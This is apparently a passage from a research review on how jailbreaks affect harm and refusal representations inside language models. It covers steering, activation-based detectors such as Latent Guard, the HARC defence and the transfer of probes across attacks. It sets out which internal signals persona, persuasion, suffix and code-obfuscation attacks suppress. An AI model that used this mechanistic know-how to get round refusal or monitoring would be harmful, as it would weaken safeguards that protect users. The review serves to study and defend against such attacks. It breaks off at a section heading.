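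At the request end, the mishandled requests in all three models grouped mainly by whether they were harmful, while at the last template token they grouped by whether the model had refused them. The researchers also tested the tokens between these two positions and just before the request end. In the middle layers, the request end was the only position where both kinds of mishandled request fell on the side that matched their harmfulness.

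The choice of prompts may account for part of this pattern. In their analysis at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues drew many of their "accepted" harmful requests from the run without template tokens. The models would refuse many of these in normal use, so we would expect them to lie near other refused requests. When Mishra and colleagues followed the same procedure on Llama 3 8B, deleting the template raised the number of accepted harmful requests from 39 to 226. Zhao and colleagues took the refused harmless requests from XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, and used other XSTest questions to calculate the harmless centre.

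To score individual prompts, Zhao and colleagues averaged the comparison over all $L$ layers. Let $h_{\text{end}}$ be the activation at the request end, $h_{\text{start}}$ the activation at the last template token, and each $\mu$ the centre of a group at the same token and layer. The two scores are

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{end}},\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{end}},\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

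$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{start}},\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}_{\text{start}},\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{accepted}}\big)\Big].$$

A positive harm score means the request is closer, on average, to the harmful centre. The researchers call these scores the model's "beliefs" about harm and refusal.

On Llama 2, the harm and refusal scores rose and fell together for requests that the model handled correctly. The harmless requests it refused had clearly negative harm scores, and many of the harmful requests it answered had positive ones. None of these requests used a jailbreak, so a mismatch between the harm score and the model's decision to refuse can occur without one.

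Subtracting one centre from the other at each token gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two directions come from largely the same prompts and differ mainly in the token used, yet their average cosine similarity on Llama 2 was about 0.1. For comparison, refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and answered requests had an average of −0.14.

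Adding either direction to harmless requests made the models refuse. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests with the harmfulness direction and up to 100% with the refusal direction. Llama 2 and Qwen2 refused far fewer with the harmfulness direction than with the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harm signal may not always be enough to make a model refuse. If so, a jailbreak could block refusal without changing whether the model recognises the harm.

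A low cosine similarity between the two directions does not show that they have different effects on the model. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added vectors perpendicular to a general harmfulness direction at one layer and found that activations in later layers usually moved towards that direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a test in which the two directions would change the model's answers differently.

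### The reply-inversion task

Both directions cause refusals, so refusals can't be used to tell them apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the correct reply to a harmful request is a word of agreement. A harmless request can contain an alarming word, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

1. The researchers present the request as something a user wants to do, and ask whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not.
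2. Without steering, the model should answer "No", because turning off the lights is harmless.
3. When they add the harmfulness direction to the tokens before the question, the answer tends to flip to "Certainly".
4. When they add the refusal direction instead, the answer generally stays "No". When they subtract it, the answer tends to become "Certainly".

They also ran the task on harmful requests, for which the model answers "Certainly" without steering. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

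The harmfulness direction pushes the model's answer towards "Certainly" and makes it refuse more plain requests. A change in how harmful the request seems to the model would produce both effects. Two simpler explanations each fail to account for one of them. If the direction only made words of refusal more likely, it would push the answer towards "No", and if it only made the model more agreeable, the model would refuse fewer plain requests. The evidence is causal because the researchers altered only the activations and left the text unchanged.

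An unchanged "No" is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since "No" was already the answer. The harmful requests are a better test, because if the direction carried the model's judgement of harm, subtracting it should have made those requests seem harmless and produced "No". On harmless requests, subtracting it pushed the answer towards "Certainly", the opposite of what a weaker perception of harm would do. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal.

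The comparison is flawed because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but the refusal direction to every token, including the template. They did so because the refusal direction had almost no effect on Qwen2 when confined to the request. Some of the contrast in the main experiment may therefore come from where they steered. When both directions are added at the same tokens, the harmfulness direction changes the judgement and the refusal direction barely changes anything, so the two still differ, but their effects are no longer opposite. The researchers also had to reword the question for different models, which sometimes ignored it and answered the original request.

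Park and colleagues reused the task on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories of harm and removed the part it shared with a general harmfulness direction. On Qwen2.5, adding the remaining vector for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of harmless instructions that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points. When asked to carry out harmless instructions with the same vector added, the model refused only 1.0% of them. The vector for illegal activity raised harm judgements by 5.1 points but led the model to refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions.

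Those results avoid part of the flaw in the original comparison, because both tests used the same vector and the refusal test steered more tokens. However, a vector that hardly raises refusals might only have made the model more inclined to say "Certainly". The categories ranked in nearly the same order on harm judgements in all three models, which counts against that explanation. Within each model, the vectors that raised harm judgements most also tended to cause the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, so harm and refusal are closely linked in these models even though they are separable.

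Zhao and colleagues got Qwen2 to judge 100% of hateful and violent requests harmless by subtracting the harm direction for that category. Subtracting a direction averaged over all categories worked on 52% of the same requests, and subtracting the one for political campaigning worked on 32%. A single general direction therefore captures only part of the harm a model registers, so a jailbroken request could score low on it while the model still registers a more specific kind of harm.

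Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, used a different method and also found that harm recognition and refusal could vary independently in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

### What jailbreaks do to the harm score

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for three kinds of jailbreak: optimised suffixes, fixed templates and persuasive rewriting. With suffixes and templates, the refusal score generally turned negative, as it does for requests the model answers, but the harm score often stayed high. With persuasion, the harm score was sometimes negative. The harm score barely changed when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests.

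This conflicts less with Ball and colleagues' results than it seems to. Ball and colleagues asked whether a jailbreak lowers the harm signal compared with the plain request, and found that it usually does. Zhao and colleagues asked whether the signal stays on the harmful side of a fixed line. If harmless requests average 0, a drop from 0.9 to 0.5 would be a loss of perceived harm on the first test but could still be recognition on the second.

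Zhao and colleagues also used the harm score as a detector, which they call Latent Guard. It flags a request when the score is above zero, and it needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to set the centres. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. All the jailbreak prompts in the comparison had succeeded, so Latent Guard's detection rate on them is also the share of successful attacks in which, by this measure, the attacked model still recognised the harm.

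| Model and detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Plain harmful request, answered | Harmless request, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Latent Guard | 100% | 41.6% | 100% | 93.9% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 76% | 45.5% | 84.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, Latent Guard | 91% | 65% | 100% | 59.3% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50% | 37.3% | 50% |
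| Qwen2 7B, Latent Guard | 100% | 75% | 53.5% | 54.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen2 7B, Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 59.4% | 50% |

All figures are the share of prompts classified correctly, so in the last column a correct answer is "harmless".

The case is strong for suffix attacks. Latent Guard still scored the request as harmful in 91 to 100% of the successful ones. It also caught every template attack on the two Llama models, but it missed almost half of those on Qwen2 and 25 to 58% of the persuasion attacks. For the missed prompts, the harm score is no evidence that the model still recognised the harm, and the lost-perception hypothesis fits at least as well. If this score measures recognition, not all jailbreaks leave recognition intact. Zhao and colleagues make the narrower claim that certain methods do.

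Llama 3 and Qwen2 also answered some harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. Latent Guard classed 41% of these requests as harmless for Llama 3 and 45% for Qwen2. So when these models fail to refuse a plain harmful request, they often seem to have detected little harm in it.

Persuasion attacks replace the original request with new text, which may be a milder request. A low harm score would then reflect the changed request rather than a failure to recognise harm. Llama Guard's results suggest this explanation because it does not use the target model's activations, yet it caught only between 0% and 18% of the persuasion attacks. It caught nearly all of the suffix attacks, which leave the harmful request in place word for word. Zhao and colleagues also identified refusals by stock phrases, so some of the jailbreaks counted as successful may have drawn harmless replies.

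### How well the harm score measures harm

The score gives every layer equal weight, though layers differ in how much they matter. In the steering experiments, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9 in both Llama models and around layer 13 in Qwen2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 32 layers, that a jailbroken request reads as harmless in 8 important ones, at −0.05 each, and that it reads as slightly harmful in the other 24, at 0.02 each. Its score is then

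$$\frac{8 \times (-0.05) + 24 \times 0.02}{32} = 0.0025,$$

and Latent Guard flags it as harmful although the layers that influence the reply most read it as harmless. The reverse could happen too.

The threshold of zero, where a request is equally similar to both centres, is also arbitrary, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best dividing line may lie elsewhere. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Latent Guard on Llama 2 caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged about 65% of the safe ones. A detector biased towards calling prompts harmful would score well on jailbreaks even if the model had not recognised the harm. This makes the 41.6% for persuasion on Llama 2 more telling, since the detector missed most of those attacks despite its bias. On Llama 3 and Qwen2, it missed about two-thirds of the unsafe ToxicChat prompts, so some of the misses on those models may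 come from the threshold.

Reading the activation at the end of the request is a problem because it depends partly on which token comes last. If most of the harmful prompts in a data set ended in a word and most of the harmless ones in punctuation, a difference in means could largely separate words from punctuation. The reply-inversion task is some evidence against this explanation, since a direction for punctuation should not make a model answer that turning off the lights could cause harm. But the task doesn't rule out an effect of the last token on the harm scores for jailbreak prompts, and adding a suffix always changes that token.

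Zhao and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues rebuilt Latent Guard on 15 models with up to 32 billion, and they devised a better test of whether the harm score merely copies the refusal decision. Take two models, A and B, and only those prompts that one refused and the other answered. Let $\pi_A$ be the probability that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one it answered, and define $\pi_B$ in the same way. Their statistic is

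$$\Pi = \pi_A + \pi_B - 1.$$

If both scores reflect only how harmful the prompts look, they rank the prompts in the same order. B answered every prompt that A refused, so the better this ranking predicts A's decisions, the worse it predicts B's. The two effects cancel, and $\Pi$ is 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, $\Pi$ is positive.

The median over pairs of models was 0.04 at the end of the request, 0.23 at the last template token, and 0.45 for the model's probability of opening its reply with a refusal. This supports the main claim of Zhao and colleagues that the signal at the end of the request is largely independent of the model's decision to refuse, in larger models too.

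A score can be independent of refusal and still be a poor measure of harm. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on 2,248 requests that other researchers or models had reworded to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. In the median model, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 75% after training on 2,000 examples of each kind, while Latent Guard reached 65% with the same examples. Persuasive framing lowered Latent Guard's ranking accuracy by 10 to 37 percentage points across all 15 models, which is consistent with the misses in the original results.

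The test also included harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers, which the original comparison lacked. In the closest reproduction of the original method, Latent Guard flagged 74% of wrapped harmful requests in the median model, but also 65% of wrapped harmless ones. The perfect detection of templates on the Llama models may therefore have depended much more on the wrapper than on the request inside it.

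If models generally registered harm that they failed to act on, the harm score should catch more harmful prompts than refusal does. Mishra and colleagues compared the two across all the rewordings and found that, at the same number of false alarms, Latent Guard's harm score caught 23% of the harmful prompts and the models' own refusals caught 32%. Among persuasively framed requests alone, however, refusals caught only 4.7%, and most of the methods that read activations caught more.

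One of those methods was a linear probe at the end of the request, trained on 2,000 examples of each kind. Persuasive framing did not reduce its accuracy. In all 15 models, it also did better on the framed prompts than a classifier trained on the same examples but given only a general-purpose numerical summary of the text. So even under persuasion, the activations at the end of the request contain information about harm that Latent Guard's comparison of averages misses.

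## The case that it depends on the kind of jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes led a model to represent a harmful request as harmless, while optimised suffixes almost never did. In July 2026, Chua and colleagues centred their account on such differences, sorting attacks by whether they suppress the harm signal, the refusal signal or both.

### Four directions

Chua and colleagues worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to compute a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at a template token after it. They also built two directions from the model's replies, to track both signals after the answer had begun.

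This required examples of harmful answers, which a safety-trained model rarely gives to plain requests, so the researchers ablated the refusal direction to get them. If $\bar{h}$ is the average activation over the first 32 tokens of a reply, the two new directions are, apart from scaling,

$$v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{harm}} = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v^{\text{resp}}_{\text{ref}} = \bar{h}_{\text{refused}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}.$$

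The harm direction comes from comparing harmful answers with answers to safe prompts. The refusal direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, and since both of these follow harmful requests, the topic should largely cancel out.

In Llama, which has 32 layers, the harm and refusal directions taken from the prompt are most alike around layer 12 and then diverge. By layer 27 they are close to perpendicular, but each still points roughly the same way as the matching direction taken from the answer. Chua and colleagues compared attacks at layer 27, where a low reading for harm doesn't imply a low reading for refusal, or the reverse.

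### Three attacks with three signatures

They tested a persona attack, a semantic rewrite by an attacker model, and an obfuscation that uses code. All the jailbreak prompts they plotted had succeeded.

| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 27 | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Suppressed | High |
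| Semantic rewrite | Below harmless prompts | Active | High |
| Code obfuscation | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts | Moderate |

The model still seems to recognize harm under the persona attack, but not under the code attack. This difference doesn't depend on the choice of layer 27. Persona prompts kept a positive harm reading from layer 12 to layer 28, while readings for code prompts stayed near zero throughout the network.

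During the answer, the harm signal returned for the persona attack and the rewrite, and partly for the code attack. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while producing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. However, they measured each group's signal at the token where it peaked, which favours high readings. The refusal signal was also high during the persona and rewrite answers, which is odd because the refusal direction points from harmful answers towards refusals. They interpret this as a refusal signal that comes too late to change the reply, but disclaimers in the answers could also produce it.

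Chowdhury and colleagues found independent support for the persona result. When one of their four role-play wrappers removed a refusal in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B or Qwen2.5 7B, the contrast between harmful and benign requests kept an average of 75 to 80% of its strength at the request, but only 9 to 14% at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the contrast kept 26 to 30% of its strength at the start of the answer. Adding the missing contrast back there restored refusal in every case at the best settings, but the researchers had computed the correction from the same requests.

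They also found that a single wrapper can work in more than one way. They ran Llama with one part of the wrapper removed, then patched the outputs of selected components from that run into a run with the full wrapper. When the removed part was the scenario framing, patching three attention heads in layer 15 reduced harmful answers by 56 percentage points. When it was the instructions about the response, the most effective patch was to an MLP in layer 10, which reduced harmful answers by 33 points. "Persona" may therefore be too coarse a category for sorting jailbreaks by mechanism.

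Chua and colleagues left out optimised suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already studied them. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found that these suffixes suppress the instruction's representation at the last template token before the reply. The suffix comes after the request, so any harm the model has registered in the request's tokens remains there, but less of that information reaches the point where the reply starts. This resembles the persona signature more than the code one.

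### An active refusal signal and a harmful answer

In Chua and colleagues' Llama results, the semantic rewrite succeeds even though it activates the refusal direction. This conflicts with a finding they list as a contribution, that successful attacks suppress that direction while the model reads the prompt. In their abstract, they make the weaker claim that attacks suppress either harm or refusal. The rewrite fits that claim, but the claim doesn't explain why a model complies when its refusal signal is active.

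A pull towards agreement may outweigh the refusal signal, as He and colleagues' results suggested for this kind of attack on Llama 2 7B. A refusal direction doesn't measure that pull. The refusal signal may also be active but weaker than for a plain request, and too weak to stop the answer.

Alternatively, the direction may be a poor measure of refusal for these prompts. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that several directions can control refusal, so one can stay active while others weaken. The direction also comes from contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, rather than refused prompts with answered ones. If it responds partly to subject matter, it would stay active whether or not the model was about to refuse, because a rewrite usually keeps the subject of the request.

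The harm reading is suspect too. Rewrites got lower harm readings than harmless prompts, and Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded text. But the readings were most negative in layers 0 to 4 and 28 to 32. In the earliest layers the model has barely begun combining words into meaning, so a strongly negative reading there more likely reflects wording or the last token than a judgement of harm. The harmful prompts used to find the direction were mostly short commands and the harmless ones came from chats, so a conversational rewrite could get a low reading because of its style alone. If so, the rewrite may not have reduced the model's perception of harm as much as the plot suggests.

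The signatures also aren't all the same on Qwen. In the Qwen plot, persona and rewrite prompts both have moderate to high readings on both axes, but in the layer-by-layer analysis, Chua and colleagues describe the rewrite's harm reading as negative on both models. Only the code attack clearly has the same signature on both.

Differences between models may be part of the reason. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined what triggers refusal in four models. In two, OLMo and GPT-OSS, refusal followed harm, although the evidence for GPT-OSS was only correlational. In a third, refusal followed broader moral content, and the result for the fourth was unclear. An attack that hides harm but not other moral content could therefore suppress refusal in one model and leave it active in another.

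### Training both signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling). It is meant to make harm and refusal activate together, so that an attack can't suppress one without suppressing the other. They fine-tuned a set of added weights, about 1% of the size of the Llama model, on plain harmful requests and harmless chats.

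For each harmful prompt, the method measures the cosine similarity $p_{\text{harm}}$ between the activation at the request end and the harm direction, and the similarity $p_{\text{ref}}$ between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. It then adds a penalty for each that falls below a margin $m$, set at 0.5:

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}).$$

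For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive similarity. The same penalties apply to the two answer directions. Two more terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's.

Despite its name, this formula does not make refusal depend on harm. If $p_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.1, the refusal penalty is 0.4 whether $p_{\text{harm}}$ is 0.6 or −0.2. The loss pushes both signals up on the same prompts, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that any coupling arises indirectly during training. After training, the two directions were more closely aligned in the targeted layers.

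They tested the method against the semantic rewrite, persuasive rewriting, a nested-fiction template and code obfuscation. They measured attack success as a judge's average score from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rather than as the share of requests that drew a harmful answer. Average attack success fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama (a 4.67-fold reduction) and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen (4.75-fold). Scores on tests of general ability barely changed. On Llama 3.1 70B, attack success fell from 0.618 to 0.064.

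Much of this improvement would be expected without the diagnosis. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals with the same data reduced the average to 0.157 on Llama. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.067, lower than HARC did. But those two models refused 24% and 49% of the harmless questions in XSTest, respectively, compared with 3.5% for HARC and 10.9% for the original model.

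A version-by-version comparison shows where the advantage comes from. It leaves out the nested-fiction template, so the averages differ from those above.

| Training | Llama, attack score | Llama, harmless refused | Qwen, attack score | Qwen, harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal examples and preservation of harmless behaviour | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
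| The same, with prompt penalties | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with answer penalties | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| All terms (HARC) | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Most of the fall in wrongful refusals comes from preserving harmless behaviour, which requires no theory of jailbreaks. Adding the penalties on harm and refusal roughly halves the remaining attack score. Training on these directions therefore helps, but every version with the penalties raised both signals. Training on harm alone, refusal alone or random directions would show whether the benefit depends on the particular diagnosis.

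The diagnosis can also be tested on individual attacks. Chua and colleagues argue that when an attack removes the harm signal from the prompt, penalties on the prompt can't be enough, and penalties on the answer must catch those cases. If so, training on answers should work better than training on prompts against both the rewrite and the code attack. It did in only one of four comparisons, the code attack on Llama (0.220 against 0.270, where lower is better). Against the rewrite, training on prompts was better on both models, scoring 0.080 on each, while training on answers scored 0.110 and 0.210.

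Code obfuscation remained the hardest attack for HARC to stop, with its success rate falling only from 0.350 to 0.290 on Llama and from 0.417 to 0.340 on Qwen. The researchers had expected this because the attack leaves little of either signal to strengthen. But the attack's unfamiliar format would explain the result equally well, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The training data contained none of the attack's prompts, and ordinary refusal training made the attack more successful on both models.

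*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) instead treats inhibition of the refusal direction as the core mechanism of jailbreaks, and trains models to refuse even with that direction ablated. Either defence could strengthen refusal even if its account of jailbreaks is wrong, so its success is weak evidence for that account.

### Do signs of success carry over between attacks?

If jailbreaks share a mechanism, a probe trained to predict whether some of them succeed should also work on others. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2024; published at the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2025) tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, built from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, on Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

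Their probes read the activation at the last token of the prompt, averaged over all layers, and predicted whether the model would give a harmful answer. Half the examples were successful jailbreaks. One probe was linear and the other two were small neural networks. When the training data included every type of attack, the probes were right on more than 80% of new prompts for the two Llama models and Ministral, and on at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen.

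Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attacks and left each out of the probes' training in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted attack was typically below 70%. Many probes did worse than random guessing, and only a few exceeded 80%. Probes transferred consistently better on Ministral, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that different attacks rely on distinct features, and that these are partly non-linear, so a single direction would miss them.

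Their evidence counts against a simple signal of success shared across attacks, but a probe might fail on a new attack for other reasons. It may have learned which attack a prompt contains and how often that attack works, which helps only with attacks it has seen. A new attack may also shift the probe's scores for all its prompts to one side of the cut-off. Accuracy would then collapse even if the probe still ranked successes above failures, which a ranking measure would have revealed.

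Data were also scarce. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack succeeded on 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300, and the median attack on 2%. Ministral had by far the most successes, with one attack above 90%, so larger samples, as well as its lack of safety training, may partly explain its better transfer. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect.

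One of their own experiments suggests that what the probes detect is general to some extent. They used probes trained on all the attacks to alter activations in a middle layer while the models answered 100 harmful requests from another collection, with no jailbreak added. Moving activations towards what the probes associated with a successful jailbreak nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers, and moving them the other way reduced it. The probes had therefore picked up something that also affects refusal of ordinary harmful requests.

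### What a shared mechanism leaves room for

Supporters of a shared mechanism can point to Ball and colleagues, who found that subtracting the jailbreak vector for one type of attack restored refusal against others, even across the two families that Wei and colleagues had proposed. A probe's failure to transfer doesn't disprove a shared mechanism, because changing the activations tests more directly what refusal depends on.

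Yet the shifts in Ball and colleagues' data also formed distinct clusters by jailbreak type. Both findings make sense if each jailbreak vector has a common part and a part specific to its type:

$$v_j = c + s_j.$$

If the specific parts all have the same length and are perpendicular to $c$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two vectors is

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \frac{\|c\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|s\|^2}.$$

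If the common and specific parts of each vector are equally long, the similarity between vectors is 0.5. Ball and colleagues found average similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, which would imply that the common part is about 1 to 1.4 times as long as the specific part. Subtracting any one vector would then undo much of the shift caused by the others.

The common part might not help a probe predict success. Ball and colleagues computed their vectors from all the requests in the training set, including those where the jailbreak failed. A shift that occurs in both failed and successful attempts can be necessary for success without distinguishing the two. Kirch and colleagues trained their probes to tell successful attempts from failed ones, and the features that distinguish them could easily differ between attacks.

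Studies of other attacks also suggest a mixture. In a case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), an expert using a tool for visualising a model's neurons judged that some families of attack make the model fail through the same pathway, while rewritten instructions use a different one. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that three methods of spreading an attack over a conversation each gave a different direction for separating harmful from benign conversations, but a direction from one method worked moderately well on the others. But the study compared attack conversations with ordinary benign ones, so the directions may partly capture each method's style of conversation.

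This mixture leaves open whether the attacks share a loss of perceived harm or a loss of refusal that they cause in different ways. In the second case, classifying attacks by the signal they suppress would describe how each one causes the loss of refusal. Restoring one signal at a time in each class of attack could distinguish these possibilities. If Chua and colleagues are right, restoring the refusal signal should stop a persona attack, while strengthening the harm signal should do little. For a rewrite attack, restoring the harm signal should matter more, because the refusal signal is already active. If restoring the same signal worked equally well on every class, that would favour a shared mechanism.

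Such a test would need benign requests in the same wrappers, because a repair can make the model refuse benign requests as well as harmful ones. When Chowdhury and colleagues steered against the effect of a role-play scenario, refusals of matched benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points on Llama and 87.4 on Gemma. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, which studied prefilled answers, found the same problem in a small Qwen model. Adding the harm direction during the answer raised refusal of harmful requests to between 71 and 83% at the best settings, but the model also refused 40 to 50% of benign ones.

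## Where in the prompt to measure, and what to compare with

Ball and colleagues found that jailbreaks lower the harm signal, while Zhao and colleagues found that it often stays high enough to mark the request as harmful. The two groups may have measured the signal at different tokens. Zhao and colleagues argue that activations at the template tokens after the request mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so researchers who measure harmfulness there mistake refusal for it. They list Ball and colleagues' study among those that use the last template token.

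If they are right, the drop that Ball and colleagues measured is weak evidence about perceived harm. Those measurements cover successful jailbreaks, which the model answers just as it answers harmless requests, so a refusal signal would be low for both. Jailbroken requests would resemble harmless ones at these tokens even if the model still perceived the harm in full.

### Which token Ball and colleagues read

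Ball and colleagues call the token the "last instruction token" in their methods and the "end of instruction token" in an appendix, but never identify it more exactly. Their diagram shows the instruction between the markers that open and close the user's turn, so the token could be the last word of the user's message or the closing marker.

Two details suggest that Ball and colleagues measured at the end of the template rather than at the user's last word. First, they cite Arditi and colleagues' finding that activations at the closing tags are directly related to refusal as their reason for repeating the analysis with a second direction. That reason would be much weaker if they had measured at the user's last word. Second, in their token-by-token plots, they describe the tokens after the end of the instruction as the answer, which seems to place the template before that point. Neither detail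 is conclusive, because a template may add only a few tokens and the plots cover 20 on each side. Zhao and colleagues' description of the study is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

The repeat, which used a direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens, partly answers the objection. If an instruction has 20 tokens and only the last carries a refusal signal, with a strength of 1, averaging reduces that strength to 0.05. A direction built this way should contain little refusal signal, yet similarity to it still fell under jailbreaks.

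However, Ball and colleagues changed only the direction in the repeat, and still measured similarity to it at the end of the instruction. If the harm and refusal directions partly align there, losing the refusal signal would also lower the reading for harm. Chua and colleagues found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 8B are most alike around layer 12 of 32, and Ball and colleagues took their readings from middle layers.

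The drop was also smaller in the repeat for most models. This could be because part of the original drop reflected refusal, or because averaging made the direction less precise, since the early words of an instruction often contain no sign of harm. The repeat makes it less likely that Ball and colleagues measured only refusal, but it can't show how much of the drop reflected a change in perceived harm.

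### No token gives a clean reading

Zhao and colleagues have further evidence that the template tokens carry refusal. They computed separate directions for different categories of harm in Qwen2 7B. The direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity with those for the other categories of 0.6 at the end of the request and 0.89 at the last template token. The higher similarity fits their account, because a refusal signal should be much the same whatever the model is refusing. But it would also fit a template token that holds a general summary of harm without the topic.

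They also cite Siu and colleagues, who kept refusal constant at the last template token by contrasting harmful and harmless requests that a model had refused. The resulting direction may not cause refusals effectively. If the token carried a strong harm signal that drives refusal, this contrast should have isolated it.

However, a reading taken at the template probably mixes refusal with something else, and harm is a reasonable candidate. In Mishra and colleagues' comparison of pairs of models, the score at the last template token followed each model's own decision to refuse about half as closely as the probability of opening with a refusal did.

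Reading at the end of the request has a different problem. When a jailbreak adds text after the request, "the end" could mean the last token of the original request or the last token of the whole user message. Later text cannot affect the reading at the end of the original request, so an attack that only adds a suffix gives the same reading there as the plain request, even if the model no longer perceives any harm by the time it replies. At the end of the whole message, the model has processed the suffix, but the last token is also different, which can change the reading by itself.

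Template tokens avoid both difficulties because they are the same in every prompt and come after all of the user's text. But refusal is also strongest at these tokens, so choosing a better token cannot settle the dispute alone, and the choice of comparison matters at least as much.

### A lower signal can still separate harmful from benign

Two questions are easy to confuse. One is whether the harm signal has fallen compared with the plain request. The other is whether the model can still tell a harmful request from a benign one inside the same jailbreak. Let $H$ be the harm reading for a harmful request and $B$ the reading for a matched benign one, with the subscript $p$ for plain requests and $w$ for the same requests inside a wrapper. The change in level is $H_w - H_p$, and the contrast inside the wrapper is $H_w - B_w$. The two are related by

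$$H_w - H_p = (B_w - B_p) + \big[(H_w - B_w) - (H_p - B_p)\big].$$

The first term on the right is the wrapper's effect on a benign request. The term in square brackets is the change in contrast. A harm signal can therefore fall because the wrapper lowers every reading, because it makes harmful and benign requests harder to tell apart, or both.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Prompt (invented readings) | Harmful request | Benign request | Fall in level | Contrast |
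|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.0 | 0.0 | – | 1.0 |
| Wrapper A | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrapper B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Wrapper C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Wrapper A cuts the harm signal by more than half, but the signal is still much stronger for the harmful request than for the benign one. Wrapper B lowers the signal by the same amount and removes nearly all of that difference. Inside wrapper C, almost any request produces a strong harm signal. A researcher who tested only harmful requests would miss this, because their signal is the same as without the wrapper, and would conclude that the model still recognised the harm.

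Ball and colleagues compared jailbroken requests with plain ones but did not put harmless requests inside the same jailbreaks, so their results can't distinguish A from B. Zhao and colleagues also left out wrapped harmless requests when they scored jailbreaks, so a high harm score could come from a wrapper like C. This is plausible because Mishra and colleagues' close copy of the same detector flagged wrapped harmless requests nearly as often as wrapped harmful ones.

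Neither question is right for every purpose. Suppose the model refuses when the reading is above 0.5, and wrapper A lowers the reading for a harmful request to 0.4. The model would then answer because the reading had dropped, as the lost-perception hypothesis holds, even though the information needed to separate harmful requests from benign ones had survived. A monitor with a cut-off of 0.5 would miss the request too, but one with a cut-off of 0 for that wrapper would catch it. A surviving difference between harmful and benign readings therefore rules out the strong claim that a jailbroken harmful request looks just like a benign one, but not the weaker claim that the model complies because it registers less harm than before.

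### Matched requests inside role-play

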